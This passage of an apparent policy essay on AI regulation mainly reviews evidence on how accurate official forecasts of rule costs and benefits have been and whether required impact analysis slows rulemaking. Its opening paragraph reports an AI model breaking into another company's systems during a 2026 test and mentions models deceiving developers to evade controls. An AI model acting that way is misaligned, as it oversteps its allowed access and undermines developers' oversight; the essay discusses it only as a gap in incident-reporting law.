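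The American definitions may already have a gap of this kind. A "critical safety incident" requires a death or injury, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into another company's systems during a test, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, would apparently fall outside the definition if it didn't deceive or hurt anyone. An official studying how models escape their limits would want that report. New York's office may be able to ask for it by regulation, but California's legislature would have to change the law.

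Entity-based rules would survive many changes in how developers train models, but they would fail if dangerous abilities became cheap to obtain, because a criminal who downloads an open-weight model a few months behind the leaders has almost no research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this and say they have no very good answer. They think rules for the largest developers would still be necessary, alongside heavy spending on protecting critical infrastructure, and they doubt that strict limits on possessing powerful models would work without close international cooperation. SB 53's opening findings include a similar warning that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks, "and additional legislation may be needed at that time."

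## How accurate forecasts of a rule's effects have been

Impact analysis is worth some delay if officials can forecast a rule's effects reasonably well. If their forecasts are usually badly wrong, it makes more sense to adopt a modest rule and correct it later. Economists have tested official forecasts for old rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, by comparing them with what happened. Agencies have little incentive to check their own forecasts, so outsiders have done most of this work, and the samples are small.

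Comparing a forecast with the outcome is difficult because nobody observes the baseline, so the outcome is an estimate too. A forecast can also be accurate by one measure and wrong by another, so a rule's critics and defenders could each quote a true figure. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) gives an invented example in which a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each on cutting daily emissions from 100 units to 25. In fact there are 200 plants, and each emits only 50 units before the rule and spends $100,000 to reach 25. The total cost is $20 million, as forecast, and the cost per plant is half the forecast. But each unit of pollution removed costs $4,000 instead of about $2,700, because there was less to remove.

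### Forecasts of cost

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, of the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, asked more than 50 experts to help them find rules with both a detailed official cost forecast and a detailed later study. Some experts were sure the evidence existed for a rule they remembered, but nobody could find it. The search produced 25 rules, mostly from EPA and OSHA. The researchers called a forecast accurate if the outcome was within 25% of it, or within the forecast's own range of error.

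| What officials forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution or exposure removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit removed | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Forecasts of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for only two. (The paper's abstract gives six as the number that were too low, but that is the number for cost per unit.) Of EPA's forecasts of cost per unit, three were too high, four too low and four accurate. Its forecasts of total cost were too high largely because its rules removed less pollution than it expected, and so also did less good. Steel companies spent far less on OSHA's 1976 coke oven standard than OSHA had forecast, mainly because many of them did not fully comply.

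The study is fairly good evidence against the suspicion that agencies understate costs to get their rules adopted. If tunnel vision led officials to do this, most costs should have turned out higher than forecast. EPA paid for part of the work and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior job there, but other reviews have found the same pattern. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviewed ten such surveys. In all ten, officials had overestimated costs more often than they underestimated them. Several of the surveys reuse the same cases, so they are not fully independent.

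Industry forecasts were worse. Simpson cites a 1997 study by Hart Hodges of twelve rules. For eleven of them, the forecast, usually industry's own, was more than double the later cost. An AI regulator that relies on developers for its cost estimates should probably expect similar overestimates. The best record Simpson found was Dutch. A 1989 forecast put the total cost of eight environmental rules at a little over €12 billion, only 13% above the later estimate. The researchers who reported this credited good national statistics.

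### Forecasts of benefits

Resources for the Future later commissioned a second set of studies, which also checked whether rules had delivered the benefits that officials forecast. The studies used roughly the same standard, counting a forecast as accurate if it was within about 25% of the actual result. Of the cost forecasts for eight federal rules, six were too high, two were too low and none was accurate. Of 18 forecasts of benefits or effectiveness, ten were too high, six were too low and two were accurate.

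The cost figures are limited evidence, because five of the six overestimates appear to come from one programme, the Department of Energy's efficiency standards for household appliances. The researchers compared actual appliance prices with the department's forecasts but did not separate the effect of the standards from the general improvement in appliances over the same years, which may explain some of the apparent error. The benefit figures cover more varied rules, and they should worry supporters of impact analysis more, because a forecast that overstates benefits can justify a rule that isn't worth having.

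### The renewable fuel standard

In 2007 Congress required American fuel companies to use more biofuel each year, reaching 36 billion gallons in 2022, about a quarter of the country's motor fuel. Sixteen billion of those gallons had to be cellulosic fuel (made from grasses, wood and the inedible parts of crops), which hardly anyone was producing at the time.

In February 2010, EPA forecast that by 2022 the Renewable Fuel Standard would make petrol 2.4 cents a gallon cheaper and diesel 12.1 cents cheaper, with net benefits of between $12.8 billion and $26 billion a year, most of them from cheaper fuel. Lade, Lin and Smith (2015), in *Ex Post Costs and Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Prices*, point out that if biofuel were going to be cheaper, companies would buy it anyway and the mandate would change nothing. A mandate that does change what they buy can only raise the total cost of fuel.

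The programme's cost is unusually easy to observe because each gallon of biofuel came with a credit, and refiners and importers had to hand in credits in proportion to the petrol and diesel they sold. The price of a credit roughly reflects how much more the most expensive gallon of biofuel in use costs than the fuel it replaces, along with what traders expect in later years. Until the end of 2012, credits for corn ethanol mostly cost between 5 and 10 cents. In January 2013 the price began to climb, reaching about $1.40 in July. The credits the industry owed for that month alone were worth just over $2 billion.

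Nearly all American petrol already contained 10% ethanol, and refiners could not easily go higher, a limit the industry calls the blend wall. Only about 16 million of more than 250 million cars could run on the next common blend, 85% ethanol, and fewer than 2% of filling stations sold it. The cellulosic fuel had not arrived either. In August 2013 EPA suggested that it would relax the 2014 requirement, and the price of credits collapsed. In January 2015 EPA still had not settled that requirement.

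Lade and colleagues multiplied credit prices by the share of biofuel the rule required to get an upper limit on what the rule added to wholesale fuel prices. For corn ethanol credits, this limit reached about 12 cents a gallon. In both 2013 and 2014 the limit exceeded EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400%. That figure overstates the usual error because it uses an upper limit at its peak, but average prices were also well above the forecast. Some observers blamed the high prices on speculators or a badly organised market. Lade and colleagues could not predict price changes from past ones, as they would expect in a working market.

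EPA missed this partly because it modelled the year 2022 and assumed companies would have built the necessary factories, pumps and cars by then. It also used a single forecast of oil prices, although oil had just fallen from nearly $140 a barrel to about $40 within months. Its other mistake was to use average costs. Suppose 13 billion gallons of biofuel cost no more than petrol, and one further billion costs $1.40 a gallon extra. The average extra cost is only 10 cents a gallon, but nobody will supply the last billion without the full $1.40 extra, so that becomes the price of a credit.

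Lade and colleagues think the size and detail of EPA's models made the results look more precise than they were and made it impractical to try many assumptions. They recommend simpler models and "stress tests" of what happens if the technology is late or prices move unfavorably, particularly when a rule depends on an industry that does not yet exist.

### The egg-safety rule

Another forecast was wrong about a rule's benefits. In July 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration issued *Prevention of Salmonella Enteritidis in Shell Eggs During Production, Storage, and Transportation* (2009), which required egg producers to control Salmonella Enteritidis, a bacterium that people catch mainly from eggs, on the farm. Producers had to register with the agency, keep records, disinfect poultry houses that tested positive and refrigerate eggs within 36 hours of laying. Large producers, which made up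 about 80% of the industry, had to comply from July 2010, according to News21's *New Egg Safety Rules*. The agency expected the rule to prevent about 79,000 illnesses a year (range 30,000 to 191,000), or 37% of those the bacterium caused, and 30 deaths a year, according to FDA's *Egg Safety Final Rule*.

*How Effective Are Federal Food Safety Regulations?* (Lutter, 2015) checked the forecast by comparing Enteritidis illnesses with illnesses from other types of salmonella, which are common in poultry but not in eggs and respond to many of the same risk factors. If the other illnesses had fallen by 5% after the rule and Enteritidis illnesses by 42%, for example, the rule could account for the 37-point difference. The records were inconsistent with a reduction as large as the agency's best estimate, but consistent with no reduction.

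The rule may still have had a small effect that was hidden by ordinary variation from year to year. Lutter also found reasons to think the agency had overestimated both the initial number of cases and how often they led to serious complications. He concludes that the benefits may be a small fraction of those forecast and lower than the forecast costs.

Minor and Parrett (2016), in *A retrospective review of the economic impact*, used a similar method on records from 1998 to 2008 and did find an effect. They attribute a reduction of between 308 and 434 illnesses a year to the rule while it was still a proposal, which suggests that some producers changed their practices before they had to. Their estimate is not directly comparable with 79,000, which includes an allowance for illnesses that no laboratory confirmed.

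When the egg rule took effect, Gene Gregory, president of the trade group United Egg Producers, claimed that farmers had "practiced the requirements of the new regulations for many years", according to Food Safety News' *Egg Producers Implement New Salmonella Controls*. A trade group has an obvious reason to play down the need for a rule. But if Gregory was even partly right, the forecast counted precautions that many farms already took as effects of the rule, and it probably overstated the costs for the same reason.

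### Why forecasts go wrong

*A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) is the most careful work on causes and covers 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton found that firms had complied in substantially different ways from those EPA expected for ten of the 13 rules, and they could explain the difference for nine of the 13. They published a peer-reviewed version, *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, in 2023. Kopits and Wolverton are EPA economists. EPA has also done its own checking in four case studies, which Kopits, McGartland and colleagues describe in *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations*.

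**Wrong baselines** were the most common cause, affecting eight of the 13 rules. When Congress limited sulphur dioxide from power stations in 1990, forecasters missed about two million tons of reductions that were coming anyway, partly because railway deregulation changed the coal market. Similarly, some carmakers had begun switching to cleaner paint before EPA required it. A wrong baseline can also make costs look too low. California's existing restrictions on some pesticides made it harder for strawberry farmers to replace methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer.

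Agencies usually estimate costs from existing equipment, partly because a court may ask them to show that compliance is possible. Firms then find cheaper ways to comply. When EPA analysed the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons in 1986, there was no commercial process for making the chemical that most new American cars used in their air conditioners a few years later. In the 1970s, officials setting a limit for a fungicide in beef relied on an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but only three cows died after farmers adjusted.

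Innovation does not always happen, as the cellulosic fuel shows. It also takes time, which critics who blame industry for exaggerating costs sometimes overlook. EPA spent two years developing the chlorofluorocarbon rule, and companies spent those years looking for substitutes. Harrington and colleagues think that if regulators had acted immediately in such cases, the costs would have been closer to the original forecasts. Part of the saving therefore came from the delay. EPA's vehicle inspection programme, however, started well after its 1992 deadline and still cost more per car than forecast.

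**Engineering models.** EPA typically estimates the cost of installing and running a particular device and assumes that everything else stays the same, but firms can respond in other ways. Some paper mills that faced new limits on waste from bleaching made less bleached paper. EPA expected railways to rebuild most of their long-distance locomotives to a cleaner standard within ten years, but they rebuilt only 6% of them, perhaps because they preferred to accept higher running costs. EPA also assumed that each car factory would decide for itself which paint to use, but car companies negotiated new paint for all their factories at once.

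Some errors come from the rulemaking procedure. An agency that loosens a rule in the last few days before issuing it often doesn't update the cost estimate. Companies complain about estimates that are too low, but hardly anyone has a reason to complain about high ones.

A forecast can also be right for partly wrong reasons. EPA expected the sulphur dioxide programme to cost between $700 million and $1.5 billion a year in its first phase, and later studies put the cost in 1995 and 1996 at $700 million to $900 million. But power companies traded fewer permits with one another than EPA had assumed, and saved money in other ways. Fraas and colleagues decline to say whether EPA's forecasts are generally too high or too low, because too few studies measure a rule's total cost.

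### Whether high forecasts show bias

David Simpson, then an EPA economist, showed that the average ratio of forecast to actual cost can exceed 1 even when forecasts are unbiased, so these findings don't prove that regulators exaggerate costs or justify discounting their forecasts. Suppose a rule has an even chance of costing $50 million or $150 million. The best forecast is $100 million, which is right on average. That forecast is twice the actual cost if the rule costs $50 million and two-thirds of it if the rule costs $150 million, so the average ratio is 1⅓. A researcher who averaged these ratios over many such rules would wrongly conclude that regulators overestimate costs by a third.

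The distortion grows as the lower possible cost falls. If the two possible costs are $10 million and $190 million, the best forecast is still $100 million, but the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is about 5.3.

Counting how many forecasts were too high can also mislead. Suppose four rules in five cost $70 million and the fifth costs $220 million. The average is $100 million, so a regulator who forecast $100 million every time would be right on average and too high 80% of the time. Simpson gives several reasons to expect costs to follow this pattern. One is that innovation usually makes compliance cheaper but sometimes fails badly, as it did with renewable fuel.

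He then tested for bias more directly, using 18 rules with usable totals for both forecast and outcome. If forecasts are unbiased, a line fitted through the pairs should start at zero and have a slope of 1. Simpson's line had a slope of 0.948, with a standard error of 0.084, so its difference from 1 could easily be due to chance. This is weak evidence, since eight of the 18 rules were Dutch and only one came from EPA. More strikingly, the ratio of forecast to outcome ranged from 0.207, meaning that the rule cost almost five times the forecast, to 11.2.

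For a break-even calculation, the size of these errors matters more than their direction. The hypothetical $500 million rule, which cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident by a tenth, broke even if that chance was 5% without the rule. If the true cost were as far from the forecast as in Simpson's two extreme cases, it would be about $45 million or $2.4 billion, and the break-even chance would be about 0.45% or 24%. Most rules will be nowhere near these extremes, but publishing only the 5% figure gives readers little idea of how uncertain it is.

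### What carries over to AI rules

The same causes of error should mostly apply to AI safety rules. As with the egg rule, an analysis of a duty that copies what leading companies already do will greatly overstate the duty's effects if it starts from the wrong baseline. Developers will also respond in ways that a simple cost estimate leaves out. If the hypothetical hacking rule applied above 10^25 operations, a developer might train a model just below that threshold, much as the paper mills gave up bleaching. The estimate of 12 developers spending $3 million each assumes that no developer does this.

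The fuel standard is most relevant to rules that depend on a safety method nobody has yet. A law requiring developers to prove that a model cannot help an attacker would likewise assume that someone will develop the method. O'Keefe and Frazier's automatability trigger avoids that assumption because the duty starts only when a cheap and accurate test exists.

A simple stress test of the hacking rule would vary the number of developers and the cost to each. With 12 developers at $1 million each, the rule would cost $12 million a year. With 50 developers at $10 million each, it would cost $500 million, about 14 times the central estimate of $36 million. EPA's fuel forecast was off by a similar factor at its worst.

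The tendency to overestimate costs may not carry over to AI safety rules. It comes partly from firms finding cheaper ways to meet a fixed target, such as a limit on lead in petrol. With AI, the progress that makes testing cheaper also makes models more capable, so the tests have to get harder, as AISI found with Zero Energy. The cost of testing could therefore rise or fall, and the record on environmental rules is little help in predicting which.

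Forecasts of the effects of AI safety rules will also be harder to check. Lutter had laboratory records of illnesses that the egg rule should have reduced and of others that it shouldn't have, and Lade and colleagues had a daily market price. Nobody has comparable data on attacks that a safety test prevented, and there are too few developers to provide much of a comparison group. Compliance costs should be easier to check, because a regulator can collect records of what developers spent.

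Regulators usually handle uncertain costs with a safety valve, which automatically relaxes a rule when compliance becomes too expensive. A safety valve would probably have helped with renewable fuel, where EPA had to cut the requirements manually and did so late. It suits AI less well, since the cost of testing a model could jump because the model has become much better at hacking. An automatic exemption would then remove the test when officials most needed the result.

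## Whether required analysis improves rules or slows them

An impact analysis can help even when its numbers are wrong. If one version of a rule would cost roughly ten times as much as another and do the same good, officials can reject the costlier one without knowing either cost exactly. Forecasts have a poor record, but the case for requiring analysis also depends on whether it has changed agencies' decisions and how much time it has added.

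### Rules that changed because of an analysis

The clearest case is leaded petrol. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to get rid of EPA's rule on lead. According to *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (Hahn and Tetlock, 2008), the first analysis put the benefits so far above the costs that officials quickly organised a more detailed one. The second estimated that cutting lead further than EPA had proposed would cost refiners less than $2 billion, while lower blood pressure in adults would be worth over $18 billion in avoided medical costs, lost wages and early deaths. The economists also found a cheaper design, worth another $200 million, that let refiners who cut lead early save the credit for later years. Christopher DeMuth, who ran the White House review, recalled that the analysis "persuaded everyone", and the administration adopted a much tighter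 rule than the one it had inherited.

This is a counterexample to Driesen's one-way ratchet, though only one, and the analysis relied on data from EPA's earlier cut.

In 1997 the economist Richard Morgenstern asked colleagues who had worked on twelve EPA rules what their analyses had achieved. All of them said the analysis had improved the rule, and they reported lower costs in all twelve cases and larger benefits in five. They were judging their own work, so this is weak evidence, but some of them also admitted that the analysis had rarely changed how EPA saw the problem. It helped officials choose how strict to be but seldom led them to a different kind of solution. If AI rules follow that pattern, an analysis might move a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations, but it probably wouldn't persuade officials to regulate companies by research budget instead of compute.

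Hahn and Tetlock, who support benefit-cost analysis, looked across many rules and found little compelling evidence that requiring it had a large effect. One test they cite, by Scott Farrow, covered 69 proposed rules from 1967 to 1991. The rules that White House review rejected cost only slightly more per life saved than the rules it accepted, but the gap should have been large if review had worked as its supporters hope. Final rules were also no better value than proposed ones. The cost per life saved varied between rules from about $100,000 for childproof cigarette lighters to over $100 billion for a rule on solid waste.

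John Graham and his colleagues claimed that major rules improved while he ran OIRA, because their average ratio of benefits to costs rose from about five to about 13. Hahn and Tetlock reply that the comparison leaves out rules whose benefits nobody had valued in dollars. In 2003 and 2004 alone, such rules cost over $3 billion. Some of the best rules of those years also resulted from earlier decisions. The off-road diesel rule, for example, followed from air-quality standards that the Clinton administration had issued in 1997.

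Hahn and Tetlock still want more analysis. Agencies may never propose their worst ideas if they know they must publish the numbers, and studies of actual rules would not detect that effect. Analysis is also cheap, at an estimated $720,000 or so per major rule, or roughly $72 million a year for 100 rules. Of 95 major rules from 1995 to 2005 with usable figures, 14 probably cost more than they were worth. Hahn and Tetlock estimate that stopping those 14 would have saved over $250 million a year. Like Graham and Noe's calculation, this comparison leaves out the cost of delay.

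### How good the analyses are

One reason for the small effect may be that many analyses are poor. Researchers usually measure quality with a scorecard, a list of things a competent analysis should contain. Hahn and Susan Dudley scored 74 American analyses of environmental rules from three administrations. Andrea Renda scored all 70 impact assessments that the European Commission had completed for major proposals by June 2005. They used different standards, so their results are only roughly comparable.

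| Share of analyses that gave | US, single best estimate | US, range | EU, single best estimate | EU, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 65% | 34% | 19% | 13% |
| Total benefits | 22% | 26% | 13% | 3% |
| Net benefits | 12% | 20% | 13% | 4% |

American impact analyses barely improved over time. Those from before the end of 1990 contained an average of 30.0 of the 76 items on Hahn and Dudley's list, and later ones averaged 30.5. Two of the American analyses estimated how many lives a rule would save but did not multiply that number by the value of a statistical life. In Europe, scores on almost every item fell over the three years that Renda studied.

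More recent evidence is no more encouraging than these older studies. Caroline Cecot and Hahn examined the analyses for 167 economically significant rules (those with the largest effects on the economy) from 2015 to 2018. Only 37 of the analyses, or 22%, put numbers on at least some costs and some benefits.

A scorecard records whether an analysis includes an estimate, not whether the estimate is right. EPA's analysis of the renewable fuel standard was large, detailed and full of numbers, so it would presumably have scored well regardless of its accuracy.

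Some agencies produce better analysis than others, and the law seems to be part of the reason. *Statutory Rulemaking Considerations and Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Bull and Ellig, 2018) covers 33 federal appeals court opinions that assessed an agency's economic analysis. When a statute listed the costs and benefits an agency had to consider, or required it to choose a particular option such as the least restrictive one, judges checked the analysis closely. When a statute only required the agency to "consider" costs, some judges were just as strict and others accepted nearly anything.

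Bull and Ellig compared quality scores for 130 economically significant rules that agencies proposed between 2008 and 2013. Agencies were more thorough in analysing the factors their statute named, and gave less attention to factors it left out or prohibited. They also explained more fully how the analysis had affected the decision. Agencies analysed costs and benefits better when an appeals court had already reviewed their analysis of a similar rule.

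These are correlations, and agencies with specific statutes may differ in other ways. EPA, for instance, employs far more economists than most. The scores also cover both the analysis and the agency's account of how it used the analysis, and that account can be more flattering than what happened. But the finding is plausible, because officials work harder on a document when they expect a hostile reader. It suggests that a law telling an AI regulator to "consider costs and benefits" would lead to inconsistent rulings and little improvement in analysis, while a list of specific effects would probably lead to better analysis by the agency and better review by judges. Bull and Ellig take no position on whether Congress should demand more analysis, and they warn that adding vague requirements could do more harm than good.

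### Financial rules in court

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that let investors who had held at least 3% of a company for three years add their own candidates for director to the company's ballot papers. Two business groups sued, and in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) a federal appeals court in Washington found that the SEC had not properly considered the rule's effects on efficiency, competition and the raising of capital, as its statutes required. The court said the SEC had "inconsistently and opportunistically framed the costs and benefits". Among other things, the SEC had not estimated what companies would spend on opposing the new candidates, and had not dealt with the objection that union and public pension funds might use the threat of a contest to win other concessions.

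The ruling led the SEC to issue new guidance in 2012 that brought its economists into rulemaking earlier and gave them more say. It is harder to tell whether the ruling improved the rules. The SEC never tried to adopt the ballot rule again, so nobody learned whether a better analysis would have supported it. Shareholders then pressed for the same right company by company, and most of the largest American companies have since granted it, usually on the rule's terms of 3% ownership for three years. This makes the companies' warnings about the rule's costs look exaggerated, though it doesn't prove that the rule was worth having.

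Two years later the same court was far more lenient. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission had required more investment funds to register and report data, and the industry complained that the agency had not estimated how much the data would help prevent a financial crisis. The judges answered that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable" and upheld the rule.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), Harvard law professor John Coates examined six financial rules or groups of rules, including the audits that Congress ordered after the Enron scandal, higher capital requirements for banks, and the Volcker Rule, which limits banks' trading on their own account. In each case he concluded that net benefits could not be estimated precisely and reliably. The estimates depended on weak evidence about cause and effect, on bad data, or on the same disputed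 models of the whole economy that central banks use to set interest rates. Coates notes that even keen supporters of benefit-cost analysis don't want to apply it to interest rates. He would have agencies describe the likely effects in words, use numbers where good ones exist, and rely on expert judgement for the rest.

Financial rules probably resemble AI safety rules more than pollution rules do. In both finance and AI, the worst harm is rare and very large, it can spread from one firm to others, and firms change their behaviour in response to the rules. If Coates is right about banks, an AI regulator that had to quantify everything would mostly produce guesses.

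Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, in *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk*, found that courts were less likely to strike down a rule with a better analysis, but only when the agency had explained how it used the analysis in its decision. Giving that explanation also carried a risk, apparently because it led judges to look harder. An agency with a weak analysis is therefore safer saying little about it, which is the opposite of what supporters of analysis want. Saying little only helps if the statute doesn't require the agency to weigh costs.

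### How long White House review takes

Delay is easier to measure, at least the part that happens at OIRA. In 2006 OIRA reviewed 600 rules and took 56 days on average, according to Hahn and Tetlock. It accepted 69% of them with changes and 27% without. By the formula for delay, a rule would have to improve by 11% to make up for a 56-day delay if its fit to the technology halves every year, and by about 1% if it halves every ten years.

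The average length of OIRA reviews varies with politics. A 2013 report by Curtis Copeland for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, found that reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. Officials told Copeland that one reason for the increase was reluctance to issue costly or controversial rules before the November 2012 election. The president's order on regulatory review normally allows OIRA 90 days.

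### Tests of ossification

Critics of required analysis are concerned with the whole process, not just OIRA's review. Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, have tested the ossification argument four times in different ways.

*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) timed 14,495 federal rules from published proposal to final rule, according to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012). The Regulatory Review says agencies began these rules between 1988 and 2006, while the paper's abstract gives the period as 1983 to 2006. The study compared rules that had to go through White House review, or through extra analysis such as the study of effects on small firms, with rules that did not, allowing for differences in agencies' budgets and legal deadlines. Agencies finished most rules well within two years, and, surprisingly, rules with the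 extra procedures finished sooner. White House review was associated with further delay only among the minority of rules that had already taken more than about 21 months.

Yackee and Yackee suggest that agencies pay more attention to rules that OIRA will see, but that review further slows rules already stuck for some other reason, such as a political fight. That may be right, but they start measuring only after OIRA's first review. OIRA reviews an important rule twice, once before the agency publishes the proposal and again before it issues the final version, so their measure leaves out any time spent on the first review.

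Older studies had already cast doubt on the argument. In a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took. In 2008, Anne Joseph O'Connell looked closely at ten agencies and found that nine took less than two years on average to finish a rule.

For their second study, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, the Wisconsin pair went further back and collected every proposal that the US Department of the Interior put out for public comment between 1950 and 1990, nearly 2,800 in all. They compared proposals from before 1976 with later ones because McGarity dates ossification from the later 1970s.

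| | Proposals from 1950–1975 | Proposals from 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Became a final rule at all | 89% | 88% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period (leaving out the early 1950s, when it often skipped public comment). Only 17 rules took five years or more.

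Yackee and Yackee conclude that evidence of serious ossification is weak. Rulemaking slowed, but partly because the subjects of the rules changed. The Fish and Wildlife Service began listing endangered species in the 1970s, and it finished fewer than 60% of those rules within a year, compared with almost all of its other rules. The documents also grew longer, which was partly an improvement. A typical rule from 1959 dismissed all public comments in one sentence, while a 1986 rule on signs and structures in a Washington park answered them in nearly 6,000 words. The rising number of rules is less persuasive evidence against ossification, because Congress kept passing laws that required more of them.

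Whether the later pace counts as slow depends on what is being regulated. Yackee and Yackee took their standard from McGarity's own writing and treated up to two years from proposal to final rule as normal. That standard is sensible for grazing permits. But if a rule's fit to the technology halves every year, only a quarter of that fit remains after two years, so an agency could easily meet the standard and still be far too slow for AI.

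Evidence from the American states is mixed. Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states. Their answers suggested that they issued many rules, apparently quickly, and gave little support to the idea that procedures hindered them. Boushey and McGrath (2024), in *Rulemaking Speed in the US States*, timed more than 250,000 rules that states issued from 1993 to 2009. They found longer delays where governors and legislatures had extensive powers of oversight, and where legislatures were more professional. Records of rules are better evidence about speed than leaders' impressions, but neither study separates economic analysis from other kinds of oversight.

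### Pierce's reply

Richard Pierce's main objection to the Interior study is that it leaves out the time before a rule is proposed. An agency may spend years preparing a proposal, because courts can reject a final rule that differs too much from it or relies on data that the agency didn't disclose. Pierce cites a study by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters of 90 EPA rules, which took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. He infers that Interior's rules took six to eight years in total.

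Pierce is right that counting from a rule's proposal leaves out the time before it, but his estimate of the total time is poorly supported. The 90 rules he relies on were all limits on toxic air pollutants, which are among the most technical rules EPA writes. He also starts from a rule that took two years after its proposal, although most of Interior's took less than one. At the same ratio, a rule that took one year after its proposal would have taken less than four years in total.

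Pierce's other objection is that the study covers all rules, when the argument is only about high-stakes ones. This is a fair point, but it leaves both sides short of evidence. Pierce concedes that nobody has systematically timed a large set of high-stakes rules, so his own position rests on case studies. Stephen Johnson's 2008 study of EPA comes closer to testing the argument, because EPA writes many contested rules. It found little sign that the agency had retreated from rulemaking between 2001 and 2005, but five years at one agency can't settle the question.

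Regulators can evidently write rules quickly when a president's main achievements depend on them. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* counts 61 major final rules that the Obama administration issued by the end of 2012 under its health-care law and the Dodd-Frank Act on banking, both passed in 2010. But regulators also missed many of the Dodd-Frank deadlines. Pierce, who proposes missed deadlines as a measure of ossification, reports that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets. Even his example of efficient rulemaking, a federal board that wrote steamboat safety rules in the 1850s without court review, took about five years to bring explosions under control.

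### Workplace health standards

Workplace safety is the slowest well-documented case. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that 58 significant standards OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Officials and outside experts blamed extra procedures, changing priorities and the high standard of evidence that courts require of OSHA.

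The silica rule shows how long one stage can take. OSHA sent its draft proposal to OIRA in February 2011. OIRA is supposed to take three months, but the proposal came out about two and a half years later, in August 2013. A study that measures time from the proposal would leave out all of that time. OSHA adopted the rule in 2016.

OSHA is a poor example of what benefit-cost analysis does, though critics of such analysis often cite it. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court held that OSHA did not have to show that the benefits of a standard for toxic substances justified its costs, because Congress had already made that choice by requiring the most protective feasible standard. OSHA still has to write an impact analysis for the White House, but much of its work goes into proving that a substance poses a significant risk and that each affected industry can afford and achieve the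 limit. Abolishing benefit-cost analysis would leave those duties in place. An AI regulator could be as slow as OSHA without ever estimating a net benefit, if its statute demanded that much proof of danger before it could act.

### Rules that never appear in the data

All these studies measure how long rules took, but only for rules that agencies proposed. If heavy procedures lead an agency to give up on its hardest rules before proposing them, the average time can fall while the public gets less protection.

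Suppose an agency plans ten rules. Eight are easy and would take 12 months each. The two most important are hard and would take 60 months each, so the average is 21.6 months. New procedures then add three months to each easy rule and make the hard ones so difficult that the agency drops them. The average falls to 15 months. A researcher would conclude that the procedures sped up rulemaking, although every surviving rule took longer. This may partly explain why Yackee and Yackee found faster rules where there were more procedures. They say they could not test for rules that agencies chose not to propose.

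Yackee and Yackee's later study, *From Legislation to Regulation*, lists 390 statutes from 1947 to 1987 that gave the Department of the Interior power to make rules. Only 160 of them (41%) had led to a final rule by the end of the study. Among the 72 statutes that ordered the department to act, the share was 63%.

That doesn't prove ossification. Impact analysis didn't exist for part of the period, and an agency may ignore an order because it is short of staff, disagrees with it, or finds the problem already solved. But the numbers do show that a study of finished rules can miss a great deal. Orders and deadlines both raised the chance of a rule, which is a practical lesson for anyone drafting an AI law. Congress sometimes goes further and writes a "hammer", a default rule that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline, but none of the 390 statutes had one.

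Agencies also time their rules for political reasons. The political scientist Rachel Potter studied more than 11,000 federal rules and found that agencies slowed down when the president, Congress or the courts looked hostile, and hurried when they looked friendly. A long delay may therefore mean that officials are waiting for a better moment, not that paperwork is holding them up. For the same reason, a quick rule is weak evidence of how burdensome the procedures are. An AI regulator that expected a more sympathetic Congress after the next election might well hold a finished rule for a year, and outsiders would probably blame the analysis for the delay.

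### A frontier AI rule

The impact analysis could stop a federal rule on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, at the agency that writes it, at OIRA or in court. On the evidence above, the analysis probably would not stop a rule the president wanted. Bridget Dooling, who used to work at OIRA, writes that staff there call it "getting rolled" when a political decision overrides their objections. A thin analysis would not make an AI rule unusual either, since only 22% of the biggest rules put numbers on both costs and benefits.

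A rule with lukewarm support is more vulnerable. OIRA would be unlikely to reject it outright, but could press the agency to weaken it, and a weakened safety rule may do almost nothing. For example, a testing requirement limited to models above 10^27 operations might cover nobody for a year or two. A compute threshold is also easier to weaken than a broad duty to take reasonable care, because reviewers can use an analysis to argue for raising or lowering a precise number, while the costs and benefits of a broad duty are much harder to estimate.

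Judges mostly ask whether the agency followed the procedure, stayed within its powers and gave reasons. Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore estimate that a typical administration wins about 70% of challenges to its rules, although the first Trump administration had lost nearly 90% by July 2019. Most of these cases are not decided on the economics. An agency could make a good argument from the futures commission's case if it explained why it could not estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and added a break-even calculation. If it claimed precise benefits and contradicted itself, it would risk losing as the SEC did.

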